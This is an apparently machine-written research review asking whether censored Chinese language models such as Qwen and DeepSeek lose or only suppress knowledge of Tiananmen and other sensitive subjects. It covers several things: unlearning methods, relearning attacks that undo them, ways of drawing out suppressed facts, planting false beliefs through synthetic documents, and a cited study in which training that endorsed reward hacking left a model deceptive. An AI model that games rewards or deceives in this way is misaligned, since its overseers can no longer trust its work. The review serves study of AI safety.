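# Do Politically Censored Chinese Language Models Lose Sensitive Knowledge or Only Suppress It?

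## How censorship enters a Chinese language model, and what the question asks

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns it learned from a huge body of writing. Some of the most widely used models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi). When users ask these models about the killings in Beijing in June 1989, or about a handful of other subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, the models often decline to answer, talk around the question or repeat the government's account as fact. Nobody seriously disputes that behaviour, but its cause is less clear. The models may lack the facts, or they may store the facts and suppress them.

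Two descriptions of Qwen, published seven months apart, disagree about whether it retains censored knowledge. CBS News wrote on 2 October 2026, in the summary line of *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". In March of that year, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had written in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models "possess knowledge they are trained to suppress", because the models occasionally answer correctly. CBS probably meant its statement figuratively, since the article also calls the model "programmed for censorship", which is consistent with either description. Taken literally, the two statements cannot both be true of the same fact in the same model. The difference matters to a company building on such a model. If the model only suppresses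 the facts, the company may be able to recover them with a better prompt or some retraining. If the model never learned them, someone has to add them, and until then the model may confabulate, producing a fluent, specific and false answer.

The events are well documented outside China. In April 1989 students gathered in Tiananmen Square, in the centre of Beijing, to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader of the Communist Party, and the gathering grew into a mass movement for political reform and against corruption. The government declared martial law in May. On the night of 3 to 4 June troops with tanks forced their way to the square and fired on crowds in the streets around it. The government put the death toll at 200 to 300, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. Tests of Chinese models repeatedly cover that night and a few other subjects: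 the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region; Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999; the Hong Kong protests of 2019; and Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in a Chinese prison and died in custody in 2017.

### From raw text to a chat service

Development starts with pretraining. The developer collects text, much of it from the web, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Most of what a model can state about 1989 without outside help starts here, as a raised probability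 for certain continuations. A statement that appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings, leaves a strong trace, while one that appears twice may leave none. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as a lossy, biased compression of the training data, which is very different from a searchable store of documents.

Developers save the weights at this point as the base checkpoint, which continues text but has not yet been trained in how to respond to users. That happens in post-training, when the developer trains the same weights further on sample dialogues and then on ratings that reward some answers over others. The model learns to follow instructions, to refuse requests for help building a bomb and, in China, to handle political questions.

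The company then runs the finished model as a hosted service, on its own servers behind an app or website. It adds hidden instructions to each conversation and may also add a service filter, which is software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks or deletes what it flags. The filter is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, does not get the filter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have all published weights.

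Censorship can act at each of these stages. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, rate the stages by how deep the control goes. They call data filtering (leaving chosen material out of the training text) "fundamental", post-training "persistent", and filters and hidden instructions "superficial". They also collect press reports of Chinese practice at every level. Companies remove "problematic" text before training and compile lists of keywords. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reportedly has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of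 President Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it.

Data filtering is the only one of these measures that can keep a model from learning a fact. Ball and Hackemann point out that a model cannot generate information missing from its pretraining text unless later training or the prompt supplies it. But real filters miss some documents. A filter that drops every document containing both "Tiananmen" and "1989" will miss a memoir that refers only to "that spring", or a Chinese post that uses "35 May" for 4 June to get past the censors. A filter for Chinese text also does not remove English text.

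Post-training comes too late to prevent learning. Whether it can undo learning is harder to say. It is tempting to picture the refusals as a mask over an untouched original, and Lin calls that picture a misconception: post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 whose censorship sits partly in its weights and partly in the filters of the official app. But shared weights do not by themselves mean that training a model to refuse destroys what it refuses to talk about. Lin also reports that outside groups have got R1 to answer sensitive questions by training it further or editing its weights. (Further training on the right answers may of course teach them afresh.)

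Censorship can act in many places, so it matters which system a tester uses. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) found DeepSeek's online service heavily censored, while an eight-billion-parameter version on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs. This is weak evidence that the censorship is all in the service, because the laptop version was a distillation. DeepSeek had taken an existing small model, at this size Llama from the American company Meta, and trained it on R1's output. The answers about 1989 may therefore have come from Llama's knowledge, not R1's. Casademunt and colleagues left a larger Llama distillation out of their tests because it produced falsehoods at a significantly lower rate than R1, and they suspect that this too was due to Llama's knowledge.

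### What the Chinese rules require

Two layers of rules apply to developers. The upper layer is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration and six other regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of training data and work to increase the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Article 17 requires a security assessment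 and a filing with the authorities for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. No article names Tiananmen or any other event.

The measures cover services to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to that public. Under the text of the measures, a company could therefore publish uncensored weights for the rest of the world and filter only its domestic app. Alibaba has not done this with Qwen3. Casademunt and colleagues found the refusals and falsehoods in the published weights, which they ran outside any Chinese service.

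The lower layer turns these principles into numerical requirements. The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), technical document TC260-003 from the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It specifies the safety assessment that a provider submits when filing a service. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) succeeded it as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped draft the first document, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

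Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", described in wording close to Article 4. The others concern discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services. The first 29 count as "illegal and unhealthy information", which providers must keep out of the training data.

| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
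|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or "unhealthy" content in a training source | Reject the source if the share exceeds 5% | Same |
| Information that Chinese law blocks | No use in training | No such clause among the training-data rules |
| Filtering before training | All training data | All training data |
| Spot check of the training data | By hand, at least 4,000 random items, at least 96% clean; by software, at least 10% of the data, at least 98% clean | Same thresholds, for each type of data |
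| Test of the model's answers | At least 90% acceptable, on samples of at least 1,000 questions | Same |
| Questions that the model should refuse | Refusal rate of at least 95%, on at least 300 questions | Same |
| Questions that the model should not refuse | Refusal rate of at most 5%, on at least 300 questions | Same |

It is unclear how binding these figures are. GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and the 2025 text puts the spot-check and refusal thresholds in an appendix "for reference", though the 5% limit, the duty to filter and the 90% pass rate are among the main requirements. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that published the English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry. But *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central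 European institute for Asian studies, describes the standards as more than advisory because providers need approval before launching. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

The limits on training data could still let a great deal of sensitive material through. A "source" in the 2025 standard can be a single website or an entire open-source dataset. A dissident news site would fail the 5% test. A general web crawl might fail because of pornography, but it is unlikely to fail because of material about 1989, which makes up a tiny share of it. Filtering then has to catch the individual documents, and the spot checks allow up to 4% of bad items in the sample that people read and 2% in the sample that software scans. In a collection of ten billion documents, 2% is 200 million, so a developer could meet every threshold and still train on more pages about Tiananmen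 than anyone could read in a lifetime. The risk list includes incitement, harm to the national image and "false and harmful information", and it is unclear whether a dry encyclopedia entry with a date and a death toll falls under any of these. Companies may do more than the minimum, but compliance with the data rules is poor evidence that any particular fact is absent from the training data.

The rules on output instead require a model to distinguish forbidden questions from harmless ones on similar topics. The bank of questions to refuse must contain at least 500, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks related to socialist values and discrimination. The bank of questions to answer has the same minimum size and must cover, among other things, China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore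 fail. CEIAS notes that a model can pass the 90% test either by refusing or by answering within state-approved limits. This probably helps explain why censored output takes several forms: refusal, where the model declines to answer; evasion, where it responds without addressing the question; and official narrative, where it states the government's account as fact.

Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. A model trained on no text about June 1989 would have no basis for treating a question about it as dangerous. Its developer would have to teach it the outline of the subject in post-training or rely on the service filter to catch such questions. Both standards also provide for service filtering, calling for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and checks on what users type in. The 2024 version has providers take measures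 such as suspending service after three unlawful inputs in a row or five in a day.

The standards do not call for removing political knowledge that a model already has. The 2025 text suggests "safety fine-tuning", which is post-training on annotated examples. Its training requirements mention unlearning (further training intended to remove particular knowledge) only as one possible remedy for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker may have planted. A company might still try unlearning on its own initiative, or remove knowledge by accident.

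Developers who follow the rules filter their data, train the model to refuse certain questions, and screen the service, all for the same product. Any of these measures could be why a user gets no answer about Tiananmen, and it is impossible to tell which from the rules alone.

### Never learned, removed or suppressed

A model may fail to state a fact for one of three reasons. It may never have learned the fact, because the developer filtered it out or because the training text mentioned it too rarely. It may have learned the fact in pretraining and lost it in later training. Or it may still store the fact, while post-training or a filter keeps it out of its answers. The third case is suppression, and the first two are loss, in the sense that nobody can recover the fact from the weights.

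Loss and suppression differ in p(f | c), the probability that the model states the fact f after the context c. The context might be a plain question in a chat window, the same question in a different language, a half-finished encyclopedia article, or an answer whose first words the tester has already written. If the weights suppress f, p(f | c) is low for the plain question but clearly above the level of guessing for some other context that does not itself give f away. (If only a service filter blocks the answer, the plain question works once someone runs the weights without the filter.) If the model has lost f, p(f | c) stays at the level of guessing in every context that does not give f away, and no change to the weights raises it short of teaching the model f. Elicitation means searching for a prompt, a sampling method or a change to the weights that makes a model state what it stores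 without teaching it the facts in question.

Testing only the finished model cannot distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never learned, because the two look the same from outside. Comparing it with the base checkpoint helps, if the developer has published one. If the base checkpoint states the fact and the finished model cannot under any elicitation, post-training probably removed the knowledge.

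The answer can also differ from one fact to the next. For a question about the symbols that people in China use to remember 4 June, Casademunt and colleagues' list of correct facts includes candles, the "Goddess of Democracy" (a statue that students put up in the square) and the image of "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks. Thousands of texts in dozens of languages mention Tank Man, whereas the name of a particular victim may appear only in a few lists. A model could easily suppress what it knows about Tank Man but never have learned the victim's name. An uncensored model might not know the name either, so a gap in knowledge is a sign of censorship only if comparable uncensored models do not share it.

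Models differ because their makers chose different text and trained them differently. In tests on about 30 topics, *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that DeepSeek refused most often, while Qwen and Ernie, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. Neither a refusal nor a false answer shows whether the model has the facts, because a false answer can come from training in the official line or from a lack of knowledge.

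Reports conflict on how much a model's answers depend on the language of the question. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, it declined to discuss "specific cases" in Chinese but gave a detailed 700-word answer in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found almost no difference between Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. CEIAS asked four Chinese models about the affairs of other countries. On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers largely taken over by official Chinese rhetoric rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, though Qwen hardly changed. All three measured the models' outputs, but the DW case is the most useful for judging what a model knows. If the service did not look its English answer up on the web, the facts about Ai Weiwei are in the weights. By the definition above, the Chinese response would then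 be suppression in one language, even if the facts are also harder to retrieve from a Chinese question for reasons unrelated to censorship.

One successful attempt to elicit a fact therefore shows that the model stores it, provided the prompt didn't reveal the answer and the model couldn't have guessed it. A prompt that mentions soldiers and tanks may reveal too much, and a model that has read about other crackdowns could guess that troops opened fire, though it could hardly guess a name or the route of an army unit. Even a hundred failures don't show that the fact is gone, because the next method might work. To judge how much failures show, one has to know how a model behaves when a fact really is gone, and the best way to learn that is to study a model whose makers removed the fact on purpose.

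## What real removal of knowledge looks like in controlled experiments

Most research on removing knowledge from language models comes from people worried about misuse. They want a published model to stay useless to a would-be bioterrorist even after he downloads the weights and trains them further. They test removal on virology, medicine and invented biographies rather than on censored political topics such as Tiananmen Square. But they know which facts their models learned and what happened to those facts afterwards, which no outsider knows about Qwen or DeepSeek-R1.

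### What each method changes

In refusal training, the developer pairs questions on a subject with refusals and trains the model on these pairs until a refusal becomes the likely reply. The examples need not contain facts about the subject, so the procedure does not target those facts.

Unlearning targets the facts themselves. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Used alone, it tends to damage the whole model, so a common variant minimises −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L(forget) is the prediction error on the unwanted text, L(retain) is the error on ordinary text and α sets the balance. Another method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), changes the activations, the numbers a model computes while making a prediction. It pushes them towards a random vector when the text concerns the unwanted subject and keeps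 them close to their original values otherwise. A cruder method trains the model on wrong answers, and of the three it is the most similar to teaching a model an official account.

Data filtering changes the training text but not the training procedure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering out medical text makes it harder to teach a model to refuse health questions. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases, and then trained the models to refuse health questions while answering others. The model pretrained with whole documents removed learned this poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. But the model pretrained with only the medical words and phrases removed refused health questions about twice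 as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

The filtered models could separate medicine from everything else but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, so selective refusals may be better evidence of knowledge than blanket ones. A Chinese model that answers one question about the spring of 1989 but refuses another probably has some knowledge of how the two differ.

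### Whether unlearning removes the fact

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. Information is gone only if the weights after unlearning contain no information about which answer was true. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model had truly unlearned that year, its weights would not differ in any predictable way had the year been 1949 instead. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure.

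Nobody can compute that quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. They took a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not teach the model those 157 facts, so if it could recall them again, it must have stored them all along.

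Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference (the formula above), RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. For facts from pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of every method, as long as unlearning had not reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by more than 5%.

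Two checks make the result more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself did not reveal the answers. In the second, they built a model with facts they knew to be hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, which left the first half intact. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

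The results differed for birthdays that the model had learned in a late round of training instead of in pretraining. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did seem to remove most of these, with recovery below 35%. Facts learned late may be easier to remove. If a Chinese model knows the main facts about June 1989, it most likely learned them in pretraining, which would make them harder to remove.

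Later work found that the retraining need not concern the same sort of fact. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a Llama model facts about 200 fictitious authors, made it unlearn ten of them and then asked it for their full names. In one comparison, training on other questions about the ten, such as where a given author was born, restored nothing, although the names appeared in the training text. Training on questions about other authors' names, worded the same way as the test, restored the forgotten names after a few updates. In another test, on Harry Potter trivia, Latin filler text restored about as much as passages about Potter did. Sentence form seems to matter more than subject, so retraining a Chinese model on modern history may have no effect simply because the training sentences have the wrong form.

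*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why unrelated training can undo unlearning. It studied networks that store knowledge as logical clauses and whose weights are easier to interpret. Training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back along the path that the erasure had taken. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness in language models to which parts of the internal representation unlearning alters. Existing methods mostly change the dominant components, which relearning easily restores. A method aimed at the minor components considerably reduced recovery of the erased knowledge, including on Deeb and Roger's set of historical years. A developer who wanted to erase an event after pretraining would therefore have better tools now than in 2024, though the Chinese standards do not require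 this.

### What a model that never learned looks like

The comparison requires a model that really lacks the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by dropping every one that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one after applying circuit breaking to it, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject.

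On multiple-choice questions, the circuit-broken models scored slightly worse than the filtered ones. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained both on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with little bearing on the subject, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) had used the same collection because a model could not learn the hazardous facts from it. Of all the tests in this literature, O'Brien and colleagues' separates suppression from loss most cleanly.

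O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted relearning it for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Slow relearning may therefore indicate that knowledge was lost, and fast relearning that it was only suppressed. Rathi and Radford's results fit that rule. Their RMU-treated model's error on medical text dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models' error fell gradually.

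But the rule fails in both directions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on text without medical documents and, every 50 steps, added one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they had left out. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With about one billion parameters, the model that had only missed the documents needed 100,000 tokens. The one that had also trained against them needed 2.09 million. So a model can relearn twenty times more slowly than one that merely never saw the material. And 100,000 tokens is not much, about the length of a novel. (Predicting medical papers is partly a matter of vocabulary and style, which a model picks up faster than it picks up particular facts.)

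In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed how quickly O'Brien and colleagues' models relearned without changing what they knew. Part of a language model works by multiplying two sets of numbers, called "queries" and "keys". Multiplying all the queries by 8 and dividing all the keys by 8 leaves every product, and so every answer, the same. But training adjusts the raw numbers, so the same training step now has a different effect. After 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology, the filtered model scored 58.5% on the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. With rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model, which then needed 225 steps to reach 60%, while the original filtered model needed 150.

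Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to be scaled. That seems too strong, because their runs lasted 293 steps on exam questions, while the original runs lasted 10,000 steps on scientific text. Their narrower point, that relearning speed alone doesn't prove whether knowledge is present or absent, is hard to dispute. But it doesn't affect the WikiText result, because knowledge that returns after training on irrelevant text must have been in the weights, however they are scaled.

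A more basic problem with retraining on the subject itself is that the training may supply the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that even harmless-looking text can give a model knowledge about the removed material that it never had. Only a comparison model that has never seen the facts, like the one in Deeb and Roger's birthday check, can rule this out.

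Suppression can also turn into loss when one model trains another. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took models that had unlearned Korean or certain kinds of arithmetic and trained randomly initialized models to imitate their output. The new models behaved like their teachers but relearned the missing skill much more slowly. A new model that learned about China only from a censored model's answers might therefore lack facts that its teacher still stores. The small distilled versions of R1 differ because they began as models with knowledge of their own.

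| Test | If the model suppresses the fact | If the model has lost the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples and varied prompts that don't reveal the answer | Correct, specific details turn up now and then | Only guesses, no better than those of a model that never saw the fact |
| Training on unrelated text | The fact often returns | The fact does not return |
| Training on similar facts that don't help to guess this one | Accuracy on this fact rises well above guessing | Accuracy stays near guessing |
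| Training on the fact itself | Usually a quick, steep recovery | Usually gradual learning, but scaling and earlier training can change the speed |
| Challenging a false answer | The model may give way and supply the true detail | The model may give way, but only to another guess |

Casademunt and colleagues' training of Qwen3 on honest answers about other subjects is a test of the third kind, or close to it.

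Filtered models also often give fluent but wrong answers about what they haven't learned. One of Rathi and Radford's models explained that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Others called bone cysts a type of bacteria or repeated themselves. These errors don't favour any particular viewpoint. So if a Chinese model's wrong answers about 1989 all favour the government's account, training in that account is a better explanation than a gap in the data, although a model could have both.

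Two further results make it harder to infer what a model knows from how its developers filtered the training data. First, filtering whole documents leaves a good deal of knowledge behind. Rathi and Radford measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as their largest filtered models. It would need one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the model with word-level filtering, and about a thirtieth of that used for the model with document filtering. Second, filtered models can still use what they read in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. A chat service with web search could therefore answer correctly about Tiananmen even if its model's weights held nothing on the subject.

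### Why one good answer outweighs many bad ones

If a model answers a question truthfully 5% of the time, the chance that n independent samples contain at least one truthful answer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one sample, about 40% for ten, and about 99% for a hundred. A tester who asks ten times will therefore get no truthful answer more often than not.

*Leak@k* (2025) points out that most unlearning studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Models that reveal nothing under greedy decoding can still leak the information when sampled repeatedly, because a single unlikely token at the start can make the rest of the answer probable.

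More samples help, but they can't prove that the knowledge is absent. If none of a hundred answers to a prompt contains the truth, the model probably gives it less than 3% of the time for that prompt, since at a higher rate a hundred misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The rate could still be 0.1%, and then a hundred samples would include the truth less than 10% of the time. It could also be much higher for a different prompt. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in ordinary models, with no censorship involved, where a model's internal scoring can rank the right answer perfectly while the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

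Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same gap. Their model is a single number that starts at zero. One training example moves it to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the fact, and every later example shrinks it by 10%. After 50 later examples, the number is about ±0.0005. A prediction that small looks like no knowledge, but its sign still identifies the fact exactly. Real models are noisier, but a fact learned early could similarly fade from the output under much later training, long before it disappeared from the weights.

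A single specific answer is therefore stronger evidence than a thousand failures, but the tester has to recognise it. This is easy when a model otherwise refuses, because any answer stands out, and much harder when it lies. If 5% of answers are true, a hundred samples will contain about five true answers and 95 false ones, with no sign of which are which, and a majority vote will pick a falsehood. The true answer may still be the most common one if the false answers are confabulations scattered over dozens of names or dates. But an official account is the same every time, so it will outnumber the true answers. The tester therefore has to know the truth already. Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from an uncensored model, and when they pooled ten answers, they counted a fact as revealed only if Qwen3 had stated it more often than it had contradicted it. That is a demanding standard for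 whether a user could learn the truth from the model. A single correct statement can be enough to show that the weights contain the fact, if it is too specific to be a guess.

Yes-or-no questions fail this last condition. If a model that knows nothing is asked whether soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in June 1989 and answers at random, it will say yes in at least one of ten samples 99.9% of the time. The question also states the fact it is supposed to test, and many models lean towards agreement. It is better to ask for the date on which the government declared martial law, because a model that knew only that the protests ran from mid-April to early June would guess correctly about one time in fifty. Multiple-choice questions fall between the two, and their answer options can accidentally hint at which one is correct. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer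 scored 46% on their four-option biology test, where blind guessing gives 25%. A long list of yes-or-no questions can provide evidence of knowledge, since guessing gets 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3% of the time. But the list must balance true and false statements, and its wording must not hint at the answers.

### Whether an official account can overwrite a fact

A model that gives the government's version of 1989 might still store the true account, or it might have come to treat the official version as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied the second possibility by implanting 24 false facts, which ranged from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news stories, textbook pages and academic papers, that took the falsehood for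 granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The models adopted most of the falsehoods. One trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false figure when it wrote software for an oven. The models mostly kept asserting the false facts when Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also did so in debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B, one of the two models Casademunt and colleagues used to study censorship. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, tended to classify the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false.

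Plausible falsehoods held up much better than blatant ones. The model with the new law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could pick out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Invented events that could well have happened held up best. The Chinese government's death toll of 200 to 300 should therefore be fairly easy to implant, while the claim that nobody died should be harder because it contradicts a great deal of other text. Putting the falsehood in the model's instructions worked much less well, because the model tended to abandon it when challenged. If a chat service enforces the official line only through hidden instructions, users should be able to argue the model out of it fairly easily.

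None of this shows that the original fact is gone. Slocum and colleagues measured what their models believed, and they say that resistance to extraction was not their concern. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give a reason to doubt that belief and erasure go together. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the false fact. They wanted the model to believe whatever the tag contained, including falsehoods that were not in its training documents. On simple questions about such new falsehoods, the share of answers that presented them as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true fact as outdated. When Sutradhar and Roger translated its activations into words midway through an answer, terms such as "false" and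 "wrong" hardly appeared, whereas they did appear in the original model.

But the training also included ordinary questions without a tag, paired with the original model's own answers, to keep the model unchanged when nobody supplied a falsehood. To the extent that this worked, the model could assert the false version with apparent conviction while its weights still stored the true one. When users pushed back, this model also gave up its falsehoods more readily than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

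Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap by examining the effects of later training. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (cheating on a task to get the score without doing the work) as acceptable and useful. The model defended this view when challenged. But when it then learned to cheat on programming problems, it also became deceptive and harmful in other ways, more so than a model not trained on the documents. The old association between cheating and bad conduct had survived. Documents that linked cheating to ethical stances the model had not previously associated with it did steer its later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny infer that synthetic documents are better at adding associations than at overriding existing ones. They studied an attitude, and factual knowledge such as a date or a death toll may behave differently.

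Deeb and Roger provide the most direct evidence on overwriting, because one of their unlearning methods trained the model on wrong answers. The model later recovered the right answers to questions from pretraining about as well as it did after the other methods. However, the training used several wrong answers to each question rather than one coherent story, and it initially lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. O'Brien and colleagues tried misinformation on a larger scale by mixing rewritten biology papers into the last phase of pretraining, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that the documents were inconsistent with each other because each was rewritten separately.

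The official account of 1989 is consistent, and Chinese state media could supply very many training documents that present it. None of these experiments implants a single coherent falsehood that thoroughly and then uses Deeb and Roger's retraining to test whether the true fact returns. Until an experiment does, it seems most likely that such training suppresses a well-documented fact without erasing it. The model might then defend the official version however long a tester argued with it, and a tester who could only talk to the model couldn't tell whether it had lost the fact.

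## Deleted answers and visible reasoning in deployed systems

Chat services sometimes show users answers that the operator meant to block. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported two examples from DeepSeek's app, which was the most downloaded in Apple's store in late January 2025. When users asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out an account of the massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology saying the subject was "beyond my current scope". When asked about the Uyghurs, it wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang, then replaced them with the same apology.

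A few days later, Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, compared the service's English and Chinese answers. The English ones were fairly frank. A 677-word answer about the camps in Xinjiang used the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", but DeepSeek deleted it after two seconds. It also deleted an 800-word history of Tibet and a 662-word analysis of Taiwan's status. In Chinese it gave the official narrative on all three topics, and Li mentions no deletions there. The model's training therefore seems to have produced Chinese answers that the filter could accept, while the filter had to remove the English ones. On Tiananmen, however, the app started an answer in both languages and cut it off at once.

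### How a finished answer disappears

Software can record an answer that is deleted too quickly for anyone to read, such as 677 words shown for two seconds. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) used this method on Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. The researchers drew up 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a program entered all 240 versions into the services' web pages five times each, with web search switched on, while other software between the browser and the server decrypted the traffic.

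A chat service sends its answer in pieces while the model is still writing, and the browser displays each piece as it arrives. A filter that checks the answer during this process can therefore flag it only after much of the text has reached the user's machine. The server then sends an error, and the browser replaces the text with an apology or a warning. In DeepSeek's traffic, a normal answer ends with the label "stop" and a deleted one with "content_filter". Auditors need that label to distinguish the filter's apology from a refusal the model wrote, because the two can look the same on screen.

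| What stops the answer | What reaches the user's machine | What this shows about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on the question | An error message | Nothing, because the model never answers |
| A filter after the web search | The links that the search found | Nothing, because the links come from the web |
| A filter on the answer | Part of the answer, or nearly all of it | The model can write this text, from its weights or from pages it has just read |
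| The model's own refusal | A complete, short refusal | The model declines, whether or not it stores the facts |

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The filters on questions were very consistent. In Chinese, every service except Baidu-Chat rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in all five runs, so the most obvious test question revealed nothing about what their models store. The filters on answers were erratic because they depended on what the model happened to write. They blocked 349 combinations of question and service at least once, but only 29 of these every time.

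When such a filter intervened, it usually did so late. Deleted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as those that were not deleted, while Kimi's broke off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

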